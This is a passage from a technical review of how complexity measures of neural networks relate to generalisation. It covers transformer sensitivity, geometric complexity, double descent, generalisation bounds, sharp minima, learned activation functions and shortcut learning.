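The comparison between transformers and recurrent networks is cleaner. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal memory. The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading recurrent design until transformers replaced it in most language tasks.

If the inputs are strings of n bits and the output is one of two classes, the natural counterpart of steepness is sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time:

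s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide it by n, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. For strings of 20 bits, this is

| Function | Average sensitivity | Divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 0.05 |
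| Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) | 3.52 | 0.18 |
| Typical random function | 10 | 0.5 |
| Parity (is the number of ones even?) | 20 | 1 |

The measure avoids two of the problems with GC. The output is only a class, so enlarging the logits has no effect, and bits have no units to rescale.

Bhattamishra and colleagues first tested networks with random weights. When the weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity, and LSTMs had higher sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, but transformers were still somewhat lower.

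They then trained both architectures on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. The networks had similar numbers of weights, and each trained until it made no errors on its training set. Across 20 datasets and 100 runs per architecture, sensitivity rose in both as they learned, but the transformers ended at much lower values. Sensitivity also rose in both architectures when they were trained on two collections of film reviews to judge whether a review was favourable.

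Although the labels were random, a function with very low sensitivity could fit these data. With 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, even the closest pair typically differs in about six positions, so no two training examples are one flip apart. A function that returns one class everywhere except at the roughly 500 training strings with the other label fits perfectly, and flipping a random bit of a random string would change its output about once in a billion trials. Fitting the data therefore put almost no constraint on the final sensitivity, and the gap between the two architectures reflects how they classify strings outside the training set.

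The list of 500 exceptions in this example is not simple in any ordinary sense, yet its average sensitivity is close to zero. Like GC, average sensitivity can miss isolated spikes.

### Why transformers resist sensitive functions

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the low sensitivity of transformers to their use of averages. Attention takes a weighted average of information from many positions. If it spreads evenly over 1,000 bits with values +1 and −1, flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.002. To compute parity, the network has to reverse its output in response to that small change.

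Large weights can provide the magnification, and so can layer normalisation, which divides by √(σ² + ε). Here σ² is the variance of the values at one position and ε is a small constant. If σ = 0.001 and ε = 0, the division magnifies differences a thousandfold. Magnification by layer normalisation is fragile, because a slight change to the weights could raise σ to 0.01 and reduce the magnification to a hundredfold.

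Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable. Consider a transformer with outputs of ±1 that is wide enough for its depth, and move its weights a tiny distance in a random direction. For long inputs, the mean squared change in its output is at least about

(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a correction that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity the ratio is 1, so almost any small nudge destroys the function. For the first bit it is 1/n, which vanishes as inputs get longer. Transformers that compute very sensitive functions therefore sit at isolated points among the possible weights, and the loss rises steeply around them. In their experiments, the minimum for parity became sharper as the inputs got longer, while the minimum for majority hardly changed. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, so it should have difficulty with these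 functions even when a solution exists.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked at how sensitivity varies between strings instead of only its average. They assume ε = 0 and prove that, with probability 1, a random transformer of width D with L layers has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero among all strings of length N, once N is large enough. For a width of 65 and two layers, this is N¹¹. A random Boolean function has only about a 63% chance of having even one such string, so the result reflects a real preference of the architecture.

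Parity has no strings of sensitivity zero, so random weights almost surely fail to compute it for all lengths. The same is true of the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, yet Kövér and colleagues confirm that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem doesn't specify how long the inputs must be before the failure appears, so it is a poor guide to what a transformer can learn at any particular length.

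The limit is even stricter for ε > 0, the usual setting in practice. With bounded weights, a transformer eventually can't separate the two classes of any non-constant function by a fixed margin. Transformers learn majority well, and the theorem for ε = 0 doesn't apply to it because it has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero.

In their experiments, the preference for low sensitivity persisted through training, and transformers trained on parity never reached the correct pattern of sensitivities. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks don't have this problem. An LSTM can store a single bit and flip it whenever it reads a one. The theory therefore gives a plausible reason for the gap that Bhattamishra and colleagues measured, but doesn't predict its size.

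### Four networks that read digits

The best argument that different architectures end at similar complexity comes from image classifiers. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) trained four networks on MNIST: a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units, a small convolutional network, and two much larger image networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. Near any given image, each output is a linear function of the 784 pixels plus a constant, so 785 numbers describe it, and almost every image had its own set of these numbers.

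For each of the ten outputs, the researchers used the training images to fit a single matrix that converts one network's lists into another's. They then classified the test images with the converted lists. Accuracy ranged from 88.7% (Inception converted to the dense network) to 98.4% (ResNet converted to Inception). The researchers suggest that the four networks solve the problem in globally similar ways.

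However, similar local maps need not be equally complex. If every list in one network were ten times the corresponding list in another, the conversion would be perfect, but GC would differ by a factor of 100. The matrices are also very flexible, with about 616,000 entries per output. Sattelberg and colleagues caution that networks trained on the same task should resemble one another to some extent, and that MNIST is a nearly linear problem.

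Another of their experiments suggests differences in complexity. They grouped the lists for each output and replaced each list with its group's average.

| Network | Original accuracy | One group per output | Ten groups per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| Small convolutional | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% |

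With one group, the classifier is linear. This preserves most of the dense network's accuracy, but Inception's accuracy falls to chance and ResNet's to just above it. The local maps of the two large networks evidently vary much more from image to image. Some of this difference may come from the training settings, since the large networks had a learning rate ten times higher and much weaker weight decay.

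### The effect of the training objective

Comparisons between architectures also have to use the same training objective, because the objective alone can change complexity substantially. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same ReLU encoder with seven objectives and counted the linear regions on a plane through three images from different classes. Some objectives used labels. Others were self-supervised, meaning the network learned without labels, for example by giving similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.

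After 100 epochs on MNIST, the ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that pulls copies of the same image together and pushes different images apart, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. SimSiam, which only pulls copies together, had 3,653 regions and 79.2% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the classifier had almost ten times as many regions as SimCLR.

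Unequal accuracy accounts for part of the gap. SupCon, a method that uses labels to decide which images belong together, finished with 2.6 times as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST. When SupCon's accuracy was about the same as SimCLR's, it had around 7,200 regions, or 1.7 times as many. The methods also used different learning rates.

Muthivhi and van Zyl also removed a component that stops SimSiam from giving every image the same output. Within about 150 steps, the network's region count fell to 5% of its initial value. The network was very simple by this measure but was failing to learn anything useful.

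### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers should compare networks at the same training error, because complexity generally rises as a network fits more of its data. Equal accuracy isn't enough for measures such as GC, since two classifiers that make no errors can still differ greatly in confidence. Researchers must therefore either match the loss and correct for the size of the logits, or use a measure that ignores output scale. They must also use the same pixel range and evaluate each function at the same points or along the same paths. The training objective and optimiser should match too, unless the aim is to compare complete training recipes.

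| Experiment | What differed | Training error | Output scale | Sampling points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues, single pictures | Type of unit | Not matched | No effect | Same grid |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, random labels | Transformer or LSTM | Zero in both | No effect | Random bit strings |
| Sattelberg and colleagues, MNIST | Architecture and recipe | Not matched | Not corrected | Same images |
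| Muthivhi and van Zyl, MNIST | Training objective | Not matched | No effect | Planes through three images |

Only the comparison between transformers and LSTMs meets the main conditions, and those architectures ended at clearly different levels of complexity. The experiments on single pictures suggest that the type of unit also affects the final complexity. In both cases, the training data left large gaps where the architecture could shape the function. The differences should be smaller when the data cover the input space densely, because every network that fits the data then has to follow the same ups and downs.

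These experiments don't settle the question for large image classifiers. The MNIST networks had related local maps, but they probably differed in how much those maps varied. A direct test would train a ResNet and a vision transformer on the same images to the same loss. It would then compare their GC divided by the squared margin at the same test images, and their total variation along the same paths. The test would need several widths of each architecture, because width can affect trained networks even though it doesn't change the Fourier complexity of random ones.

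## Does lower complexity predict better generalisation?

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested whether simpler networks do better on new data. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, varying the architecture, optimiser and other settings. They then measured the norm of each network's input Jacobian at test images, which reflects how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Networks with smaller norms tended to generalise better. Random labels and full-batch training, which both tend to harm generalisation, also made the networks more sensitive.

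The norm even carried information about single test images, but part of this follows from the choice of measure. Novak and colleagues differentiated the network's final probabilities, whereas geometric complexity (GC) uses the logits. With two classes, let q be the probability of one class and z the difference between the logits. Then

∇q = q(1 − q)∇z.

The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q = 0.5 and 0.0099 when q = 0.99. So the same slope in the logits gives a norm about 25 times larger when the network is unsure (q = 0.5) than when it is confident (q = 0.99), and unsure predictions are wrong more often. Some of the correlation therefore reflects confidence rather than the shape of the logit function.

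Forouzesh and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the result to convolutional networks and to tasks other than image classification. Sensitivity predicted the test loss even before training, and measuring it requires no labels. They also found a fairly strong relation between sensitivity and the variance part of the loss. If we train the same architecture many times with different random choices, the variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average, and the bias is the error of that average.

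Khromov and Singh sketch a reason for this relation. The difference between one trained network and the average of all runs is at most their difference at the origin, plus the amount by which each function can change between the origin and x. Squaring and averaging gives

variance ≤ 3(A + B) · (mean of ‖x‖²) + constant,

where A is the squared Lipschitz constant of the averaged function and B is the mean squared Lipschitz constant of the individual networks. Flat functions therefore can't scatter much. But this is only a ceiling, and it covers only one part of the error. A network that outputs zero for every input has no variance, and all its error is bias.

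### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. Small models have high error because they miss real patterns. Larger ones do better until they start to fit noise, and the error rises again. In neural networks, the error often peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the network is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls a second time. This double descent is a problem for any measure of complexity based on the number of weights, because the largest networks can have the lowest test error.

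A linear model shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of features, and there is one training example, with label 1. With a single feature, the model is at the threshold, and only one weight fits. If the feature equals 0.1 at that example, the weight must be 10. Adding a second feature that equals 0.9 there takes the model past the threshold. Many pairs of weights now fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the pair with the smallest norm, about 0.12 and 1.10. The norm of the weights has fallen from 10 to 1.1, and further features can only reduce it.

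To look for double descent in geometric complexity (GC), Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 128, where 64 is the standard width, with three runs at each. At the end of training, both GC and test loss followed a double descent curve as width increased. When they plotted test loss against GC instead of width, the points formed a noisy version of the classical U-shaped curve.

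This U shape means lower GC is better only up to a point. The networks with low GC and high loss are presumably too narrow to fit the data. The exact shape is uncertain because the researchers fitted the trend with a sixth-degree polynomial, which can change direction up to five times.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman found the same pattern across more architectures in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023). They trained convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, with up to 20% of the training images mislabelled. To isolate the effect of width, they trained the convolutional networks and ResNets without weight decay or batch normalisation. Steepness rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, closely following the test error.

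Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is really an average, the square root of the mean squared spectral norm at the training points. This makes it closely related to GC. If its value is S, the GC of a ten-class network lies between S² and 10S².

Two further results suggest that the widest networks are simpler overall, not just at their training points. Gamba and colleagues found that the average steepness also peaked at the threshold on test images and on random noise far from any real image. The weights of most layers also moved furthest from their starting values, in relative terms, near the threshold. Networks at the threshold needed long training to fit the last examples, and their steepness kept rising throughout. Much wider networks fitted the data quickly, after which their steepness grew only slowly.

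Khromov and Singh reported double descent in the lower and upper Lipschitz bounds for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 (averaged over four runs) and in several other settings. Explicit regularisation could weaken double descent in both the test loss and the Lipschitz bounds.

This agreement is impressive, but both curves come from varying width, which affects much more than steepness. The experiments with shuffled labels show that a network can be smoother than others without generalising at all. Khromov and Singh found that steepness rose and then fell with width at every noise level, including completely random labels, and that the widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. Yet no network can learn from random labels to predict the correct class of new images.

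### A bound based on GC and the margin

Munn and colleagues tried to turn the correlation into a guarantee. They consider a network that sorts inputs into k classes after training on m independent examples. According to their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the network misclassifies a new example is at most

R(γ) + 36√(kπ) · (a + √(Gρ/δ)) / (γm) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2m).

| Symbol | Meaning |
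|---|---|
| γ | A margin, the lead that we require the correct logit to have over the others |
| R(γ) | The share of training examples with a margin of γ or less |
| G | An upper limit on GC over the whole data distribution |
| a | An upper limit on the size of the average logit vector |
| ρ | The Poincaré constant of the input distribution |

The first term counts training examples that the network gets wrong or only just gets right. The second depends on complexity, and the third accounts for chance in which examples were sampled.

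The Poincaré constant links slopes to variation. It is a number ρ for which every function u satisfies

variance of u ≤ ρ · (mean squared slope of u).

For a standard Gaussian distribution, ρ = 1. If the data form two separate clusters, no finite ρ works, because a function can be 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other with zero slope wherever there are data. A thin bridge of data between the clusters makes ρ finite but large. Suppose 0.1% of the data lie evenly on a bridge of length 1, and the function rises steadily from 0 to 1 along it. Its variance is about 0.25 and its mean squared slope is 0.001, so ρ is at least about 250. Munn and colleagues argue that real images satisfy the condition because one image can change smoothly into another, but this doesn't establish how large ρ is.

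The margin γ in the denominator accounts for the scale of the logits. Rescaling the logits and γ together leaves the first two terms unchanged, so shrinking a network's logits doesn't improve the bound, and greater confidence alone doesn't worsen it.

However, the theorem can't be correct as stated, because a function with narrow spikes is a counterexample. Suppose the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, and each gets one of two labels by a fair coin flip. Like the pyramid-shaped function described earlier, a function that is zero apart from a very narrow spike at each of 50,000 training points can give every correct label a margin above 1 and still have almost no GC over the whole distribution. With a = G = γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound puts this function's error below 3%, but its true error is 50%.

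The proof has a gap. A standard inequality shows that any single function with low GC rarely takes a large value at a random input, but the proof then assumes that all such functions stay small at all the training inputs at once. The assumption fails because a function with low GC can have narrow spikes at the training inputs. A valid guarantee would need a further condition to exclude such functions, such as a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

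In experiments that don't depend on the theorem, Munn and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100,000 steps, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With both kinds of labels, geometric complexity and the generalisation gap grew at similar rates during training.

These plots show only a trend, because Munn and colleagues rescaled the GC curves to meet the gap for random labels and reported no numerical value for the bound. Dividing GC by the margin, as the theorem does, also removed its growth during training, although the generalisation gap kept growing. Of the two quantities, only raw GC, which depends on the scale of the logits, followed the gap over time.

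### Neural collapse and transfer to new classes

A classifier's last layer receives a list of numbers for each image, called its embedding. Late in training, the embeddings of each class often gather tightly around the class average, and the class averages spread out until they are all about equally far apart. This is neural collapse. For classes i and j, the standard measure is

V = (variance within i + variance within j) / (2 · squared distance between their averages).

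If each class has variance 1, V is 0.01 when the class averages are 10 apart and 0.25 when they are 2 apart. The overall measure, NC, averages V over all pairs of classes, so a lower NC means more collapse. Scaling all the embeddings by the same factor doesn't change NC.

In their work on transfer learning, Munn and colleagues measured the GC of the embedding instead of the logits. They reasoned that a function with small slopes can't spread the members of a class far apart, and proved that

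NC ≤ ρ · GC/(k − 1) · Σ 1/dᵢⱼ²,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the averages of classes i and j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs.

This inequality is correct but too loose to establish collapse. The Poincaré condition bounds the variance of the whole dataset, including the variance between classes, which collapse does not remove. Two classes at distance d contribute d²/4 to the variance through their separation alone. Hence ρ · GC is at least d²/4, and the right-hand side of the inequality is at least ½ even when NC is zero. For k classes it is at least (k − 1)/2, or 4.5 for CIFAR-10.

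The same problem weakens a second generalisation bound, which limits the error of a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average. Munn and colleagues describe this bound as non-vacuous and fairly tight for VGG-13, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. But they estimated the Poincaré constant, about 1,000, by comparing the two sides of the inequality above in their own experiments, and they left out the term with the Lipschitz constant. With ten classes and 5,000 images per class, the remaining term is at least about 1.4 for embeddings of 512 numbers, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The term falls to about 0.3 for embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The close fit is therefore little evidence that the bound would be useful on a new problem.

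In VGG-13, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties all lowered the embedding's geometric complexity (GC) and increased neural collapse. These settings affect many things besides GC, so Munn and colleagues also penalised GC directly, and again found that lower GC came with more neural collapse.

They then tested whether low GC helps a network learn classes it has never seen. They trained a ResNet18 on one set of classes from CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 for learning from few examples. With the embedding frozen, they trained a new classifier on other classes, using only five labelled images of each. Networks with lower GC on the original classes showed more collapse on the new ones and classified them more accurately. A larger convolutional network, VGG-16, gave similar results on mini-ImageNet.

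In these transfer experiments, the researchers varied GC through the learning rate, batch size and weight penalty, so another effect of those settings could have produced the improvement. Their theory also requires the new classes to be combinations of the old ones, as "dog" combines many breeds, and they admit this is hard to check in practice. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to language models, where each possible next token is a class. There are usually far more tokens than embedding dimensions, so the class averages can't all be equally far apart.

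### Measures that fail under controlled changes

Each study so far tests one or two measures on networks that its authors chose. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and tested more than 40 complexity measures. Some measures looked promising, but others failed unexpectedly. For example, a measure that predicts generalisation when only the learning rate changes may not do so when the depth changes.

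Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, considered even this approach too lenient because it averaged over many comparisons. Suppose a measure ranks pairs of networks correctly 95% of the time in each of four settings, but only 10% of the time in a fifth. Its average is 78%, even though it ranks most pairs incorrectly in the fifth setting. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst performance across the situations it should explain.

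Both comparisons predate GC, but we can apply the stricter standard to the results we have.

| Change | GC | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate or smaller batch | Falls | Improves |
| More width, beyond the interpolation threshold | Falls | Improves |
| More width, in networks too small to fit the data | Rises | Improves at first |
| More wrong labels, measured at peak test accuracy | Falls | Normally gets worse |
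| Logits divided by ten | Falls a hundredfold | Same accuracy |

GC passes the first two tests and fails the others. Its defenders can reply that the failures have known causes, and that we should compare networks only if they fit the same data equally well and have similar margins. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to saying that low GC is a sign of good generalisation among comparable networks. We also need to know quite a lot about two networks to tell whether they are comparable.

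### Why no bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) gives a more fundamental reason to expect failures. It proves that in the overparametrised setting, no bound computed only from the training data and the learned function can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

Generalisation is hard to predict from complexity because the same training set can come from different data distributions. Suppose a network fits 1,000 images perfectly. Its error on new images might be 5%, or it might be 50% because the labels of all other images are coin flips. Any number computed from the network and its training data is the same in both cases. An upper bound on error computed this way must be at least 50% to hold in the second case, which is 45 percentage points too high in the first.

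Bounds that also take the training procedure into account don't fully solve the problem. Gastpar and colleagues showed that if an algorithm learns some kinds of data well, no bound can be tight for that algorithm on all data. Assuming a small Poincaré constant doesn't exempt GC bounds from these results, because the constant describes only the inputs and doesn't restrict the labels.

The usual reply is that a bound doesn't have to be tight for every kind of data. One that is tight for photographs would be valuable even if it were useless for coin flips. Gastpar and colleagues say that their results allow other interpretations. But such a bound has to include an assumption about how real labels relate to real inputs, and low complexity alone doesn't provide one.

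### Sharp minima that generalise well

Another objection concerns the link between simple functions and flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Researchers have associated flat minima with good generalisation since the 1990s. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function, so later researchers developed measures of sharpness that such rescaling does not affect.

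Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used measures of this kind in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* and found that better networks often sat at sharper minima. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 ten times in each of six ways, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of examples each time. Augmentation means randomly rotating and cropping the training images. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method designed to find flat minima by lowering the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. For both measures in the table, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

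| Training | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks performed worst, and sharpness rose with accuracy throughout the table. But on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and made the minima slightly flatter. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that, among networks trained without regularisation, flatter minima had smaller generalisation gaps, as the older theory predicts. This relation disappeared among networks trained with augmentation and SAM.

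The networks' confidence may explain some of the result. Both sharpness measures use derivatives of the cross-entropy loss, which almost vanish where a network is confident and correct. Adding each gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of 100% for the baseline but 97.7% for augmentation with SAM. The baseline may therefore look flat because it is almost certain about every training image. The networks trained with SAM alone also reached 100%, so we can't tell from accuracy whether they were also less certain than the baseline.

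A smaller experiment supports the idea that sharpness can depend on what the task requires. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate points on two concentric circles, and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the new points correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. The slope of the output with respect to the input must also grow, because the output has to change by the same amount over a shorter distance.

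None of these experiments measured GC, so they don't show that complex functions generalise better. Sharpness describes how the loss responds to the weights, while GC describes how the logits respond to the input, so a network at a sharp minimum can still have low GC. But the results weaken the argument that regularisation works by finding flat minima, which in turn have low GC and generalise well, because regularisation often doesn't find flat minima.

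### Predicting, explaining and reducing the gap

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three uses of complexity as one. One use is predicting which of two networks will generalise better, which requires only a correlation that holds for the networks in question. The evidence supports this use for networks that fit the same data and differ in learning rate, batch size or width. The practical benefit is modest, because anyone with spare labelled data can measure the test error directly and more reliably. Complexity is more useful when labels are scarce, or before training, when there is no test error to measure.

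*Explaining* the gap by low complexity requires assuming, as other explanations based on simplicity do, that similar inputs usually have the same label. It also requires evidence that complexity itself makes the difference. The width, learning rate and batch size experiments can't provide this evidence, because each of those settings could improve generalisation in some other way. No proven bound provides it either, since the GC margin bound fails on spiky functions and the bound based on neural collapse is too loose.

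Penalising complexity can reduce the generalisation gap even without a full explanation of the gap. When Dherin and colleagues penalised GC directly, test accuracy rose. They also cite work by Geiping and colleagues, who trained on the full dataset at every step, which normally hurts generalisation. Adding an explicit penalty similar to the implicit one in SGD raised test accuracy to the level of small-batch training. That penalty acts on the gradient of the loss and affects GC only indirectly.

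Such penalties have had little practical impact outside a few specialised areas. Khromov and Singh suggest that very wide networks may already be smooth enough without them. The right penalty strength also depends on the task, since a strong enough penalty on GC would reduce any network to a constant function.

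## Tasks on which a bias toward simple functions does harm

A preference for simple functions helps a network generalise only if the target function is simple in the same sense. Parity, which is 1 for a bit string with an odd number of ones and 0 for one with an even number, is the standard example of a target for which this preference fails. Suppose a network trains on all labelled ten-bit strings except one. The ten strings that differ from the missing one in a single bit all have the opposite label, so a network biased toward giving similar inputs the same label will get the missing string wrong.

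Yet parity can be described very briefly as whether the number of ones is odd. How simple it is for a network depends on the network's units. If s is the number of ones, parity equals ½ − ½cos(πs), which a network can compute with a single sine unit. For 20-bit strings, a zigzag line through the same values has 19 bends, and a network with one layer of ReLU units uses a separate unit for each.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues tested networks on three tasks of this kind. Each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether the remainder of their sum divided by M is at most M/2. Adding 1 to one of the numbers changes the label about 20% of the time for M = 10, 29% for M = 7 and 50% for M = 4. A four-layer ReLU network solved the task with M = 10, but on the other two it could fit every training example and still failed on new ones.

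Teney and colleagues then tried tanh, Gaussian and sine units, and multiplied each unit's input by a constant α. A larger α makes these networks oscillate more. With a well-chosen α, some of them solved all three tasks, and for Gaussian units the best α was higher when the labels changed more often. But some kinds of unit failed at every α, so matching the network's complexity to the target's helped but wasn't enough.

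### Learning the activation function

A unit's activation function is the rule that turns its input into its output. In the 2025 work that introduced total variation along paths, Teney and colleagues searched for the best activation function for each dataset. They represented the function by about 50 points of adjustable height, joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. The search has two nested loops.

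1. The inner loop starts a network from new random weights and trains it on part of the training data, with the activation function fixed.
2. The outer loop measures the trained network's loss on held-out data and adjusts the heights of the points to reduce it. The inner loop then starts again with new weights and a new split of the data.

After the search, the researchers fixed the activation function and trained ordinary networks with it from scratch. The held-out data steer the search towards functions that generalise, and the new weights keep the activation from fitting only one starting point. To save computation, they searched with narrow networks and traced the effect of each adjustment through only the last few steps of the inner loop, typically five.

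They measured complexity on 200 paths between training examples with different labels. For each path, they subtracted the straight line between the output's values at the two ends, then added up the sizes of the changes in what remained. A steady rise from 0 to 1 therefore scores 0, while a sudden jump halfway along scores 2. Without the subtraction, both would score 1.

On four image classification datasets, the learned activation functions performed little or no better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. When it started from zero, it ended at wavelets, which are short ripples that look nothing like ReLU but worked about as well.

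The results changed when the same images were used for a regression task, in which the network had to output the class number. The table gives test accuracy for networks with four hidden layers, with each output rounded to the nearest class.

| Dataset | ReLU | Activation learned on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
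| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

More complex networks were also more accurate on the regression tasks, but not on classification. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks partly explains their difficulty with regression. However, these regression tasks are unusual because the targets are arbitrary class numbers. In CIFAR-10, aeroplanes are class 0 and trucks are class 9, so a network that can't tell which of the two an image shows predicts 4.5, halfway between deer and dog. The result may not apply to smoothly varying quantities such as temperature.

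A better fit to the training data could also explain part of the gain. For a network with one hidden layer on FashionMNIST, the learned activation raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.2%. An activation chosen only to reduce the training loss reached 56.7%, so most of the improvement didn't require searching for an activation that generalises better.

Complexity doesn't explain all the differences in accuracy either. On SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same total variation. Learning the activations had evidently changed some other property that affects generalisation.

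### Tables of data

Fully connected networks often do worse than decision trees on tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of electricity prices. In such data, a small change in one column, like Sunday to Monday, can abruptly change the correct answer, whereas similar images usually have the same label.

Teney and colleagues compared neural networks with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on 16 tabular classification datasets. ReLU networks generally did worse than the trees. Networks with learned activations, or with tanh units and a tuned α, matched them. The best networks applied a separate learned function to each column before the first layer and sometimes beat the trees.

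Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some datasets, where ReLU networks did well, and at higher complexity on others, where learned activations helped more. But besides raising complexity, the separate functions for each column let the network make sharp cuts along individual columns, as a decision tree does. The task may require these cuts rather than higher complexity.

### Algorithmic tasks

Teney and colleagues also tested networks with one hidden layer on the arithmetic tasks that researchers use to study grokking, or delayed generalisation. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner than ReLU networks. The learned activation resembled a sine wave, whose frequency varied with the task. This makes sense because modular addition is also periodic.

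A single activation learned on 22 such tasks together gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The researchers take this as evidence that grokking comes from a mismatch between the network and the data. However, some networks with learned activations lost test accuracy when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that grokked kept theirs.

*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) describes a different search, in which Google's Gemini models propose activation functions and an evolutionary procedure selects among them. The search tested candidates on small artificial problems and found functions that generalised better on CLRS-30, a benchmark of classical algorithms, without lowering performance on ImageNet.

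### Shortcuts

A simplicity bias can also do harm when there are two ways to predict the label in the training data. In shortcut learning, a network relies on an easy feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this in *Neural Redshift* with handwritten digits. They attached a column of grey pixels to each image, whose brightness (the "colour") matched the digit's value in about 97% of the training images. The network had to output that value on a scale from 0 to 1. In the test images, either the colour or the digit was random.

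Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units relied on colour when α was small. They recognised the digit best at an intermediate α, and less well at larger values. Teney and colleagues score the networks by one minus the average error and treat 0.5 as chance, but a network that always answers 0.5 would score about 0.72.

In their later work, they joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, with both halves indicating the same label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and when the digit became uninformative, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Using an activation function learned for the CIFAR-10 half made the network rely more on the picture, but it was still less accurate than a network trained on pictures paired with uninformative digits. With enough training, the network with the learned activation function went back to relying mainly on the digit.

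This shows that the choice of unit influences which feature a network uses. Searching for a better unit isn't a general solution to shortcuts, because this search used held-out data in which only the picture predicted the label, and someone who doesn't know about a shortcut can't prepare such data.

### Different kinds of image task

ReLU networks seem to suit image classification in general, but Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found differences between kinds of image task. They used CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. In the ResNet versions, they replaced ReLU with a function whose smoothness depends on a parameter β (β = 1 is ReLU, and lower values are smoother), then trained the models further on CIFAR-10.

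Total variation along paths hardly changed with β, so Chang and colleagues devised another measure. They split each image into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), blended two images in one band at a time, and recorded how much the output changed. Their measure of simplicity bias is the sensitivity to coarse patterns divided by the sensitivity to fine detail. For ResNet-50, this ratio rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.42 at β = 0.6.

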